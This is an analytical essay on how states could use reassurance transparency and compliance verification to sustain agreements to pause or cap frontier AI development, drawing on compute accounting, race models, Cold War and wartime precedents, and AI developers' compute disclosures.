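# Transparency to calm rivals and inspection to catch cheating in agreements to restrain AI

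## Two reasons for rivals to open their AI programmes to each other

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Governments that come to fear these systems, or a race to build them, could make a restraint agreement, in which states agree to pause, slow or cap frontier AI development. To make the agreement last, they would probably have to show each other parts of programmes that they increasingly regard as matters of national security. One reason to do so is to calm a rival that overestimates them, and the other is to let a rival check that they are keeping their word.

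Suppose that the United States and China agree to train no AI system larger than today's for two years. Both governments intend to keep the agreement and prefer the pause to a race, but neither can be sure that the other does. Washington suspects that a Chinese military laboratory is hiding a stronger system than any it has shown. Beijing thinks that American companies are about to start racing in secret. In this invented example, a government scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If it puts the chance that its rival will race at *p*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is below one third. So a government that prefers the pause to every alternative will still abandon it if it sees a 40% chance that its rival will race, even if the true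 chance is zero.

A government's belief that its rival is ahead affects a different part of the calculation, the value of mutual restraint. The pause then seems to freeze the government in an inferior position, so mutual restraint is worth less to it, say 3.2 instead of 4. With the other scores unchanged, it holds back only while *p* is below about 9%. It also takes precautions that the pause permits, buying chips, building power stations and keeping its best researchers on call. These alarm the rival, which raises its own estimate and prepares in turn, until one of them withdraws. Neither side has cheated, so even an inspector with access to every building in both countries would have had no violation to report.

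These scores describe one kind of rivalry. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each government would want to race even when certain that the other was holding back, so correcting its beliefs would change nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses it to explain why states without verification may be unable to reach otherwise desirable deals. A good chance of catching a cheat in time to respond helps in this case. Lindley, in a book on how transparency affects war and peace, takes a similar pair of problems from the theory of bargaining between states. Two sides may disagree about their relative power, or they may be unable to make credible promises because they cannot monitor each other. Better information can correct the estimates in the first case and make the promises checkable in the second.

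### The two purposes and their older relatives

Reassurance transparency is information a state gives rivals so that they stop overestimating its strength, activity or hostile intent. Compliance verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreed rule, using methods that must work even if that state is lying.

Both reasons rest on the idea that enemies can gain from cooperating about the very weapons they point at each other. The classic statement of this idea is Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that arms control was possible because the military relationship between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2019). The two sides share an interest in making war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. Daley (2026) notes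 in *Proving the Negative* that Schelling and Halperin treated arms control as an enlargement of military strategy. A government that opens part of its programme to a rival is therefore still pursuing its own security. Their notion of arms control also covered cooperation without a treaty, so it applies when a state reassures a rival without signing anything.

Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, listed three purposes of inspection. It detects violations so that the victim can seek redress, it deters violators through the threat of detection, and, if well designed, it reassures the parties. A given system may serve all or only some of these purposes. For treaties in general, Chayes and Chayes (1998), in *Transparency, Norms, and Strategic Interaction*, credit transparency with coordination, reassurance and deterrence. States can adjust their conduct to how others apply a rule, those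 willing to comply if others do can see that others are complying, and those tempted to cheat must consider the risk of exposure. Antonia Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, later wrote that would-be violators need deterring and compliers need reassurance.

The word "reassurance" can mislead in these lists. It mostly refers to the relief of learning that others are obeying a rule, which compliance verification provides. Reassurance transparency also addresses fears that no rule covers, such as a mistaken fear that a rival owns twice as many AI chips as it does.

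### Compute, FLOP and the ways of reporting them

Proposals for both purposes tend to begin with hardware. The chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the calculations done on them, are usually called "compute". The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that proposals start with hardware because data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects that fill large buildings, draw a lot of power and come mostly from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

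A training run is the process that produces a model. Chips work through an enormous body of data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, each called a FLOP. If 20,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days, they perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because 40,000 chips could perform the same total in 50 days, a limit stated in FLOP does not depend on how a developer spreads the work across chips and time. It also does not measure how good the resulting model is.

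A declaration is a state's formal statement of what it holds or does, such as its stock of AI chips. A notification concerns one event, such as a large training run, and goes out before or soon after it starts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out compute would check for that notice before granting access. A data exchange is a set of reciprocal declarations that states make regularly and in an agreed format, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do under the START treaty on nuclear arms.

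States also watch each other from outside with their own tools, such as satellites, which are called national technical means. Koremenos and Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, give the example of listening for the seismic waves of underground nuclear tests, and point out that such methods seldom need permission and that most treaties do not mention them. The watched state can still help. Chayes recounts that during the Cold War the superpowers opened the roofs of missile silos as a satellite passed over, so that the other side could see that the declared missiles were still inside. Opening the roof of a data centre would achieve little, because satellites can find the building and its power supply but give little idea of what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that outside observation is of limited use for checking rules about computation.

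### Where the two purposes part

In reassurance transparency, the state that opens up chooses which facts to show in order to answer a particular fear. In compliance verification, the choice has to depend on the rule and the rival's doubts, because a cheat who could choose which buildings the inspectors entered would send them to buildings that held no evidence. Abbott (1993) made an earlier version of this distinction in *Trust but Verify*, a study of the major arms control treaties of the preceding 30 years. Abbott used "assurance" to mean a state gathering information about itself and giving it to others, and "verification" to mean a state finding out about others through its own efforts.

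Abbott's distinction depends on who gathers the information, but that does not always match the purpose of gathering it. A state may report on itself to show that it is keeping a rule, and a satellite photograph of an empty building site may calm the government that took it. The inspected state also usually takes part in the inspection. Harack and colleagues call it the Prover, which tries to demonstrate its compliance, while the Verifier draws conclusions from all the available evidence, including what the Prover did not offer.

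Reassurance, unlike verification, does not need a rule that someone could break. A state can publish the size of its chip stock with no agreement to comply with or violate. Daley describes a case that involves both, in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation, but accept no limit on how large a run may be. Daley considers mutual warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but still useful because it makes surprise less damaging. Most of what the two governments learn serves to reassure them, but the duty to declare is a rule, so somebody has to look for undeclared runs. Daley says the bargain fails if a large enough lead in AI would be lasting and decisive, because the leader would then have little reason to give warning.

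Lying matters to both purposes, in different ways. A verification method has to work even when the party being checked lies, and its designers do well to assume that party is skilled at lying. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) plan for well-resourced governments that are trying to defeat the checks. They are therefore doubtful about methods that might catch a careless company, such as inferring the kind of work a chip is doing from its power consumption.

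Reassurance transparency is meant for a state that really is weaker or calmer than its rival believes, and it typically fails when the rival does not believe the truth. Koremenos and Raustiala note that the fear of inaccurate reports limits what self-reporting can achieve. An honest state may therefore have to use an inspector's methods to make its own figures convincing. Even a neutral witness may not be enough. Along the buffer zone in Cyprus, the two sides may repair their fortifications but not upgrade them. It is not always clear whether a building crew is repairing or upgrading, so UN peacekeepers investigate and report. Lindley found that in several incidents each side was so suspicious that the reports might not have calmed it, whatever they contained.

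The two purposes also differ in what a successful result shows. If inspectors find nothing, the state probably kept one particular rule, as far as their methods could tell in the places they looked. That is not evidence that the state is weak, and it is only slight evidence that it is friendly. It may not even show that the rule is working. Daley warns that as training methods become more efficient, a run that stays within a compute limit can produce the capability the limit was meant to prevent. A disclosure that the rival believes shows how strong or how busy the state is, but not whether it will keep a promise.

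### One chip count, two uses

The same instrument can serve both purposes. Suppose a state declares 400,000 AI chips in twelve data centres and lets foreign inspectors count them, when its rival's intelligence services had estimated 700,000. If the rival accepts the lower figure, it has to revise its view of what the state could do quickly. At the speed assumed above, and with perfect coordination between the chips, a run of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take less than three days on 700,000 chips and five days on 400,000. The count can only correct the rival's estimate, not reveal a violation, because no agreement in this example limits the number of chips. A rounded national total might correct the estimate nearly as well as a list of addresses, which the rival could also use to target spying and missile strikes.

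If the agreement also bans large training runs, the chip count becomes a baseline, and a rounded total is no longer good enough. In the simplest version that Scher and Thiergart describe, international inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras, chiefly to make sure that declared chips are not moved somewhere unmonitored. The inspectors need to know where each group of chips is and to be able to return. These checks establish only where the chips are, so inspectors need other evidence to tell whether the chips are carrying out a forbidden run.

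The count has the same weakness for either purpose. It can establish correctness (the 400,000 declared chips exist and are where the state said they were) but not, by itself, completeness (the state left nothing out). The rival still has to decide whether its old estimate was wrong or whether another 300,000 chips are in a thirteenth building. And if the rival mainly fears a secret training method that gets more out of each chip, even a perfect count will leave it about as frightened as before.

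## Finding out which mistaken belief drives the fear

A government's fear of a rival often takes the form of a single conclusion, such as that the rival could have a decisive AI system by the spring. Several estimates lie behind that conclusion, and any of them may be wrong. Suppose that a dangerous level of capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach with today's training methods. The time the rival needs is then

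*T* = 10²⁷ ÷ (*N* × *s* × *r* × *g*)

where *N* is the number of chips it has, *s* is the share of them it can put on the job, *r* is the number of operations each chip sustains per second, and *g* is how many times more efficient its methods are than the known ones. With 400,000 chips, half of them available, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second from each, and no secret methods (*g* = 1), *T* is about 145 days. It drops to 72 if the rival really has 800,000 chips. It also drops to 72 if all 400,000 are available, or if the rival's methods are twice as efficient as outsiders think. Any of these mistakes would alarm a government equally, but a chip count would correct only a mistake about the number of chips.

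Besides undermining a pause, such errors can make the technology more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study states that must divide their effort between winning a race and making the technology safe. They note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into winning and so raise the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone.

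Someone designing a restraint agreement therefore has to work out which mistaken belief drives the fear before choosing what to disclose. A government can be wrong about how much compute its rival has, what the rival is training, how capable the rival's unreleased models are, what the rival intends, whether the rival is breaking an agreement, or how fast the rival could break out. Breakout means leaving restraint, openly or secretly, to gain a lead before others can respond.

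### What would correct each belief

Mistaken beliefs about compute are the easiest of these to correct, because outsiders can already make fair estimates of it. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that the data centres it rents had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, converts this into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and gets a broadly similar answer from press reports of OpenAI's spending. It estimates that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had the equivalent of a million or more H100s, but had to rely partly on an internal OpenAI memo for that figure.

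Ownership of AI chips is a poor guide to their use. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of that served its cloud business, and its frontier laboratory shared the rest with other uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably had less than half of the world total. A government that honestly declared every AI chip in the country could therefore lead a rival to overestimate its frontier programme, unless it also declared how the chips were used. It can provide both the count and the uses if its companies report to it, but inspectors still have to look for chips it left out.

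It is harder to establish what those chips are training today. An honest state can easily announce that a large run is starting, but to show that none is under way, it has to account for every chip in the country. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job and the chip-hours it used, and publish how it divides its compute between capabilities research and other work. They concede that the basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to defeat it. They think extra auditing could keep the error at about 6% even then. Six per cent of 400,000 chips is 24,000, which at the speed assumed above could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The method might therefore be accurate enough to show that a rival is not racing at full speed, but the rival could still hide a substantial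 run.

A state can also show that an unreleased model exists and how well it does on tests, but it cannot easily show that no better model exists. Even the test results are awkward to share. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, a high level of access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that even people who saw all of this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. A Chinese ministry can hardly expect to see more than an American company shows the readers of an American evaluator's report.

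Inspectors cannot count intentions as they can count chips. A sincere plan to keep a pause looks the same on paper as a forged one, and the next government can abandon even a sincere plan. Conduct that would set back a state preparing to race, such as leaving chips idle where rivals can see them, gives those rivals some indirect evidence of intent. But many fears about intent rest on a more specific belief. If Washington miscounts the chips at a Chinese military laboratory and concludes that Beijing plans to race, the count is what needs correcting, and correcting it may ease Washington's suspicion of Beijing's plans.

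Fear of cheating is different because an honest state and a cheat would make the same declaration. The government in the earlier example abandons the pause if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its rival will race. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival is already racing in secret. A declaration of innocence would leave that estimate at 40%. Now suppose inspectors would catch a secret racer 60% of the time and would never accuse an honest state. If they find nothing, the chance of cheating falls to 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6), or about 21%, and the government can keep to the pause. An honest rival can lower the estimate this way only by admitting inspectors whose choices it does not control.

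Breakout speed combines several of these quantities, some much easier to reveal than others. A rival can count chips and power stations, but it cannot inspect *g*, the efficiency of the training methods, unless the other side discloses those methods, which would let the rival use them too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers often multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency and call the product "effective compute". Better software in effect gives a developer a larger compute budget with the same hardware.

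For a worried government, *T* itself matters less than the response window, the time it has to act between detecting a breakout and losing its position. If *T* is 145 days and inspectors would recognise a forbidden run within 30 days, the window is 115 days. If methods hidden from inspectors double efficiency and so halve *T*, the window shrinks to about 42 days, a loss of nearly two thirds.

| Belief about the rival | Evidence that would correct it | Could a truthful rival supply it? | What does the work |
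|---|---|---|---|
| How much compute it has | Chip counts, electrical capacity, purchase records | Yes, if its companies report to the government | Disclosure, with inspection to look for hidden sites |
| What it is training now | Notifications of runs, logs of how chips are used | Yes for a run it announces; "no large run" has to cover every chip | Disclosure for announced runs, inspection for the rest |
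| How capable its unreleased models are | Test results from evaluators with inside access | Partly; it cannot easily show that no better model exists | Disclosure, in part |
| What it intends | Conduct that would be costly for a state preparing to race | Only indirectly | Neither |
| Whether it is breaking an agreement | Checks that a cheat could not steer | Only by letting inspectors in | Inspection |
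| How fast it could break out | Number and location of chips, efficiency of training methods | The chips, yes; the methods only by giving them away | Disclosure and inspection for chips, neither for methods |

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was opening up a dangerous lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could hit the United States from Soviet territory. This belief was about a stock of hardware, so it resembles the compute row of the table. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that in late 1957 the CIA expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and Air Force intelligence expected 500. By early 1960 the CIA had lowered its forecast to 36 by the end of that year, but the Soviets had deployed only two.

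The mistake arose partly because critics compared the number of missiles that intelligence agencies projected the Soviets *could* deploy with the smaller number that the United States planned to deploy. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates did not give Congress an estimate of what the Soviets would probably do until January 1960. The high figures also helped the Air Force as an institution and Democrats running against the government's record, including John F. Kennedy. An analyst could make the same faulty comparison with AI by setting all the chips a rival could buy against the chips the analyst's own country has on order.

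According to the table, a truthful rival could have corrected this belief by publishing a number. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles was less important than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. He would have lost the bluff's deterrent value by publishing the true number. The talking papers in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) describe the Soviets as doing all in their power to deny the United States the data it sought.

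American satellites supplied the data anyway. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty, but that only a mission in late 1961 gave definitive proof that no ICBMs filled the unexplored parts of Siberia. In September 1961 the US intelligence agencies sharply cut their estimate of current Soviet strength, to between 10 and 25 launchers. The text of their estimate, the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, shows some of the reasoning, although censors have removed references to its sources. The analysts knew what installations at the Soviet test range looked like and that deployment sites closely resembled them. They had good coverage of more than half of the territory where deployment was most likely, and many suspected sites turned out to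 hold no missiles.

This was still an inference from an incomplete search. Of the five complexes the analysts listed as confirmed or possible, two were in places they had never suspected. They set the top of their range at 25 to allow for others they had missed.

The new number also corrected only one belief. The same analysts expected 75 to 125 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and thought the Soviets could then add 100 or even 150 a year. They took some comfort in believing they would detect the construction, which would give Washington time to respond. Their estimate of medium-range missile launchers, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe, stayed at 250 to 300, and they were now more confident in it.

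Air Force intelligence rejected the lower ICBM figure. Its chief had seen the same new evidence as everyone else, but he argued that the Soviets had had a reliable missile early and must have deployed it in substantial numbers. He estimated that they had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have 250 in mid-1963. Disclosure by the Soviets might not have persuaded him either, especially since he would have suspected them of lying.

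### The German atomic bomb

During the Second World War, the Allies feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb before they did. They were mistaken about what Germany was doing and what it intended. Preston (2017) writes that they wrongly assumed the German government was trying to develop a bomb, and did not learn there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never turned it into a large industrial programme like the Manhattan Project. The Allies kept worrying, partly because the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Werner Heisenberg was working for the Nazis. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein said in 1947 he would have done nothing for the bomb had he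 known the Germans would fail.

Limited favourable evidence did little to calm anyone. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered the Alsos Mission to find out how far the Germans had got with a bomb. In Italy the mission reached the physicists Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, who guessed that a German bomb would take at least a decade. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that the mission still had nothing conclusive. Two scientists who had not worked for Germany on the problem could not rule out a secret programme. The mission needed captured laboratories, interrogations and some 400 secret German reports to establish that there was no trace of even the early stages of bomb development. This counts as inspection in the table's terms, but it depended on winning the war.

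Germany had no reason to supply the evidence sooner. Its enemies were trying to destroy it, and a believable admission of weakness would have freed them to put their effort elsewhere. The Allies would also have had good reason to suspect a trick. They could not ask about German uranium research without hinting at their own. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, explains that much of the project's secrecy was meant to keep Germany from learning that the Americans and British were working on a bomb.

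The table records whether a truthful rival *could* supply the evidence, but both cases show that the rival must also want to. Khrushchev knew what the Americans feared and welcomed their fear, while Germany could gain nothing by calming its enemies. Reassurance requires a rival that knows about the fear and expects to be better off without it. Governments that want a pause to last would often meet that condition. A government that hopes to deter others by seeming ahead would not, and neither would a company that relies on its lead to raise money.

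### Anthropic's compute figures

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them put the company at a competitive disadvantage but thought the matter too important for continued secrecy, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

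The disclosure corrects a belief about the size of past training runs. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates such figures from prices and hardware, had guessed that the Opus 4 models in the Claude family took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In the discussion following *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov halved the estimate of the hardware behind them, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. Anthropic had made a similar correction before. Willison (2025) reproduced a note from a writer whom the company had contacted to say that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, though future models would be much bigger. Outsiders still overestimated many of the later models. A correction about one model doesn't reveal the size of the next, and Anthropic had told the writer to expect growth.

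Kaplan's wording allows large exceptions. Nesov pointed out that because Kaplan said only "most," the strongest released models could have used more. The statement also does not cover models that Anthropic has not released. In addition, a FLOP is not always the same amount of work. Chips can perform at least twice as many operations per second if they use less precise numbers, and Nesov could not tell which precision the figure referred to.

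It is also weak evidence of how many chips Anthropic has. Epoch AI attributed a million or more H100 equivalents to the company at the end of 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, and with perfect coordination, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days, which is less than 1% of what they could do in a year. Much of the rest of their capacity serves customers, and developers also use compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. A rival that fears Anthropic's total resources therefore has no reason to change its mind.

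A rival that fears the company's methods has reason to worry more after the disclosure. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Anyone can test a released Claude model, so outsiders already had a fair idea of its effective compute. If a model took a third of the operations they had assumed, its training methods must be three times as efficient as they had thought. In the calculation at the start of this section, setting *g* to 3 shortens the 145 days to 48. The disclosure lowered the estimate of operations used and raised the estimate of the methods' efficiency by the same factor, and neither declarations nor inspectors can easily check that efficiency.

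*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's further claim that as research productivity rises, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it put no limit on the speed of its internal research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but the size of a single training run has become a poor measure of how capable the resulting model is.

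This matters for fears of cheating too, because a site with fewer chips is easier to hide. backslashN called the news really bad for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that matching it with the better methods of late 2026 would still take 10²⁶, with more for its successors. At the assumed speed, a secret 100-day run would need about 87,000 chips for 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about 29,000 for 10²⁶. A hidden programme of that size would be a serious but not hopeless problem for inspectors, though the number of chips needed will fall as methods improve.

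Kaplan's article also corrected beliefs about unreleased models, and this correction gave rivals more to fear. It included results for three models that Anthropic had kept internal. On the company's own index, which combines many tests, its best released model scored 179.4 and the internal model from November scored 186.3, a larger gap than the gain between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A foreign government that had judged Anthropic by its public products would have had to raise its estimate.

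The choice of measure affects how much such a disclosure corrects a mistaken belief. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. A rival that saw only the losses would have concluded that Anthropic's models were not improving.

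### What Chinese and American observers get wrong

Public evidence of what analysts believe about foreign AI programmes is much better than public evidence of what officials believe. Governments rarely publish their current estimates of a rival. The missile-gap estimates, for example, became public only after the argument was over. Reactions in the technical press are a weak substitute for official estimates, but they show what a well-informed reader in the other country assumed.

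机器之心 told its Chinese readers that Anthropic's compute figures contradicted the industry's intuition, so the overestimate was probably common among Chinese specialists as well as Western ones. If Chinese planners shared it, they may have believed that the American lead came from enormous training runs, when more of it came from methods they could not see. Americans who refused to believe the low training figures published by the Chinese company DeepSeek had reasoned similarly, inferring from its capable model that it had more chips than it admitted.

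In both countries, then, some observers seem to have inferred hardware from capability, which works only if they know how efficient the training was. A government that makes this mistake will present its conclusion as a belief about compute. If its rival answers with an accurate chip count, the government will have to decide whether the count is false or the rival's methods are better than it thought. Before offering the count, the rival should find out whether the estimate came from evidence about chips, such as purchases and power lines, or from a model's performance. If it came from performance, the rival should expect the count to start a new argument about its methods.

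## Predicting whether the truth will calm the race or speed it up

An accurate disclosure can calm a rival only if the truth is milder than what the rival already believes. This may have been the case with China's AI programme in 2025. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites a finding by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that neither public rhetoric nor public evidence about investment supported the view that China was racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. An honest Chinese declaration might have calmed an American official who believed in such a race. But proof that China had 400,000 chips would not calm American officials who thought it had 300,000.

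Learning that a rival is weaker than feared can also fail to calm a race. When the missile gap proved to be a myth in 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The American build-up continued anyway, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

Good news can speed up a race. Suppose a government believes it is two years behind and has partly given up on catching up. If it learns that the gap is only two months, it has less to fear but much more reason to hurry.

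### When both sides learn that they are close

Emery-Xu and colleagues examine this problem with a model of two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state *i* has a research capability *x*ᵢ, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The state then chooses a safety level *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance one for one, so its performance in the race is *k*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ. It beats its rival *j* with probability

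e^(*m*·*k*ᵢ) ÷ (e^(*m*·*k*ᵢ) + e^(*m*·*k*ⱼ))

The winner uses the technology, safely with probability *s*ᵢ and otherwise causing a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory at 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them. If η is 1, a state is indifferent between a disaster and its rival's safe victory.

The number *m* measures the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably better performance brings victory. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52.5% of the time if *m* is 1 and 73% of the time if *m* is 10. The value of *m* therefore strongly affects the temptation to cut corners. If two equally capable states have η at 0.9 and safety at 0.5, each can expect a payoff of 0.275. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.4, its expected payoff falls to 0.234 when *m* is 1 but rises to 0.306 when *m* is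 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three information conditions. With no information, a state does not know even its own capability. With private information, it knows its own capability but not its rival's, and with public information it knows both. The no-information condition is always at least as safe as the private one, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has little idea whether cutting corners on safety would benefit it. But governments usually know something about their own programmes, so the useful comparison is between private and public information.

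Public information has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the laggard has little hope and the leader can be careful and still stay ahead. States that discover they are close cut safety sharply. For example, when *m* is so large that the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 takes no risk, while a leader that is ahead by 0.1 sets safety at 0.11, and disaster follows 89% of the time.

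With private information, the danger comes from weak states that guess they are behind and take risks to catch up. If the better performer always wins, a weak state can win only when its rival is also weak. Close races, which are the danger with public information, occur whenever the two states have similar capabilities, whether weak or strong. If capabilities range from 0 to 3 and η is 0.9, the formulas give a disaster risk of about 27% with public information and 13% with private information.

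Public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness (*m*) is high. As *m* falls, two states that know they are nearly level quickly become more careful, because a small cut in safety no longer adds much to their chance of winning. A weak state that cannot see its rival expects a larger gap, so a modest fall in *m* hardly changes its calculation. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and η at 0.9, the comparison reverses at about *m* = 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

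Nobody can measure decisiveness (*m*) directly, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confident researchers are about the path ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it was spending heavily to finish first. Decisiveness is probably high if AI developers can predict what a larger training run will give them, and low if they are waiting for an unknown discovery. A disclosure that would calm rivals early in a race could therefore be dangerous near the end.

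The historical cases in the paper fit this pattern, though they illustrate the model rather than test it. Before October 1957 the United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. Sputnik's launch corrected the mistake. Eisenhower revived a delayed programme, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race.

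The model describes a single contest in which states cannot make agreements and do not choose what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information works differently where agreements are possible, because each state can make its conduct depend on the other's. Their results are a better guide to what happens if a restraint agreement collapses or never starts than to a pause that both sides are keeping.

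### Warnings that give away progress

Disclosing a danger can also show a rival how far its competitor has got. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders, but OpenAI also learned from it that Anthropic had a model capable of finding them. Ding (2026) models the choice facing a laboratory in this position in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

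In Ding's model, a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a danger can issue a public warning or stay silent. The warning proves that the danger exists but doesn't disclose the laboratory's capability. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, though, so a rival can treat the warning as a clue that the laboratory's project is advanced. The rival then decides whether to keep its planned pace or accelerate.

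In Ding's numerical example, a rival that accelerates gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it is not. Either way it loses 3, or 6 if it knows that the danger is real. After a warning, the rival therefore accelerates only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced. Since 70% of laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced, requiring them all to publish would lead the rival to accelerate after every warning, despite believing that the technology was dangerous.

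When reporting is voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have a more valuable lead to lose. In the example, they lose 3 if the rival accelerates, while other laboratories lose 1. As a result, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival takes this into account. If it accelerated after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that only 44% of warnings would come from them, and the rival would be worse off accelerating. If it never accelerated, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and it would gain by accelerating. In the model's equilibrium, the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings.

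Now suppose that laboratories can also report dangers to defenders confidentially, without the rival seeing. In the example, a confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning and prevents only two thirds as much harm. Even so, when laboratories have this option, the rival accelerates after only 8% of public warnings. If it accelerated more often, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and public warnings would no longer be a sign of progress. The reporting rate also rises, to 31% among advanced laboratories and 33% among the others. Accident risk falls by more than six times as much as with public warnings alone.

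Rewarding laboratories for public warnings can backfire. Ding finds that when there is no confidential channel, a large enough reward leads to more warnings but also makes the rival accelerate after each one, which leaves accident risk higher than if nobody could issue warnings. An equal reward for confidential reports avoids this, because the laboratory then has no financial reason to go public.

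These results depend on the rival having a realistic chance of catching up. Ding notes that if the lead were insurmountable, news of progress would discourage the rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that rivals who know they are far apart compete less.

The percentages come from chosen inputs and are not estimates of how real companies behave. Ding says public records cannot show whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. There is better evidence that news of progress can spur a rival. OpenAI said it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

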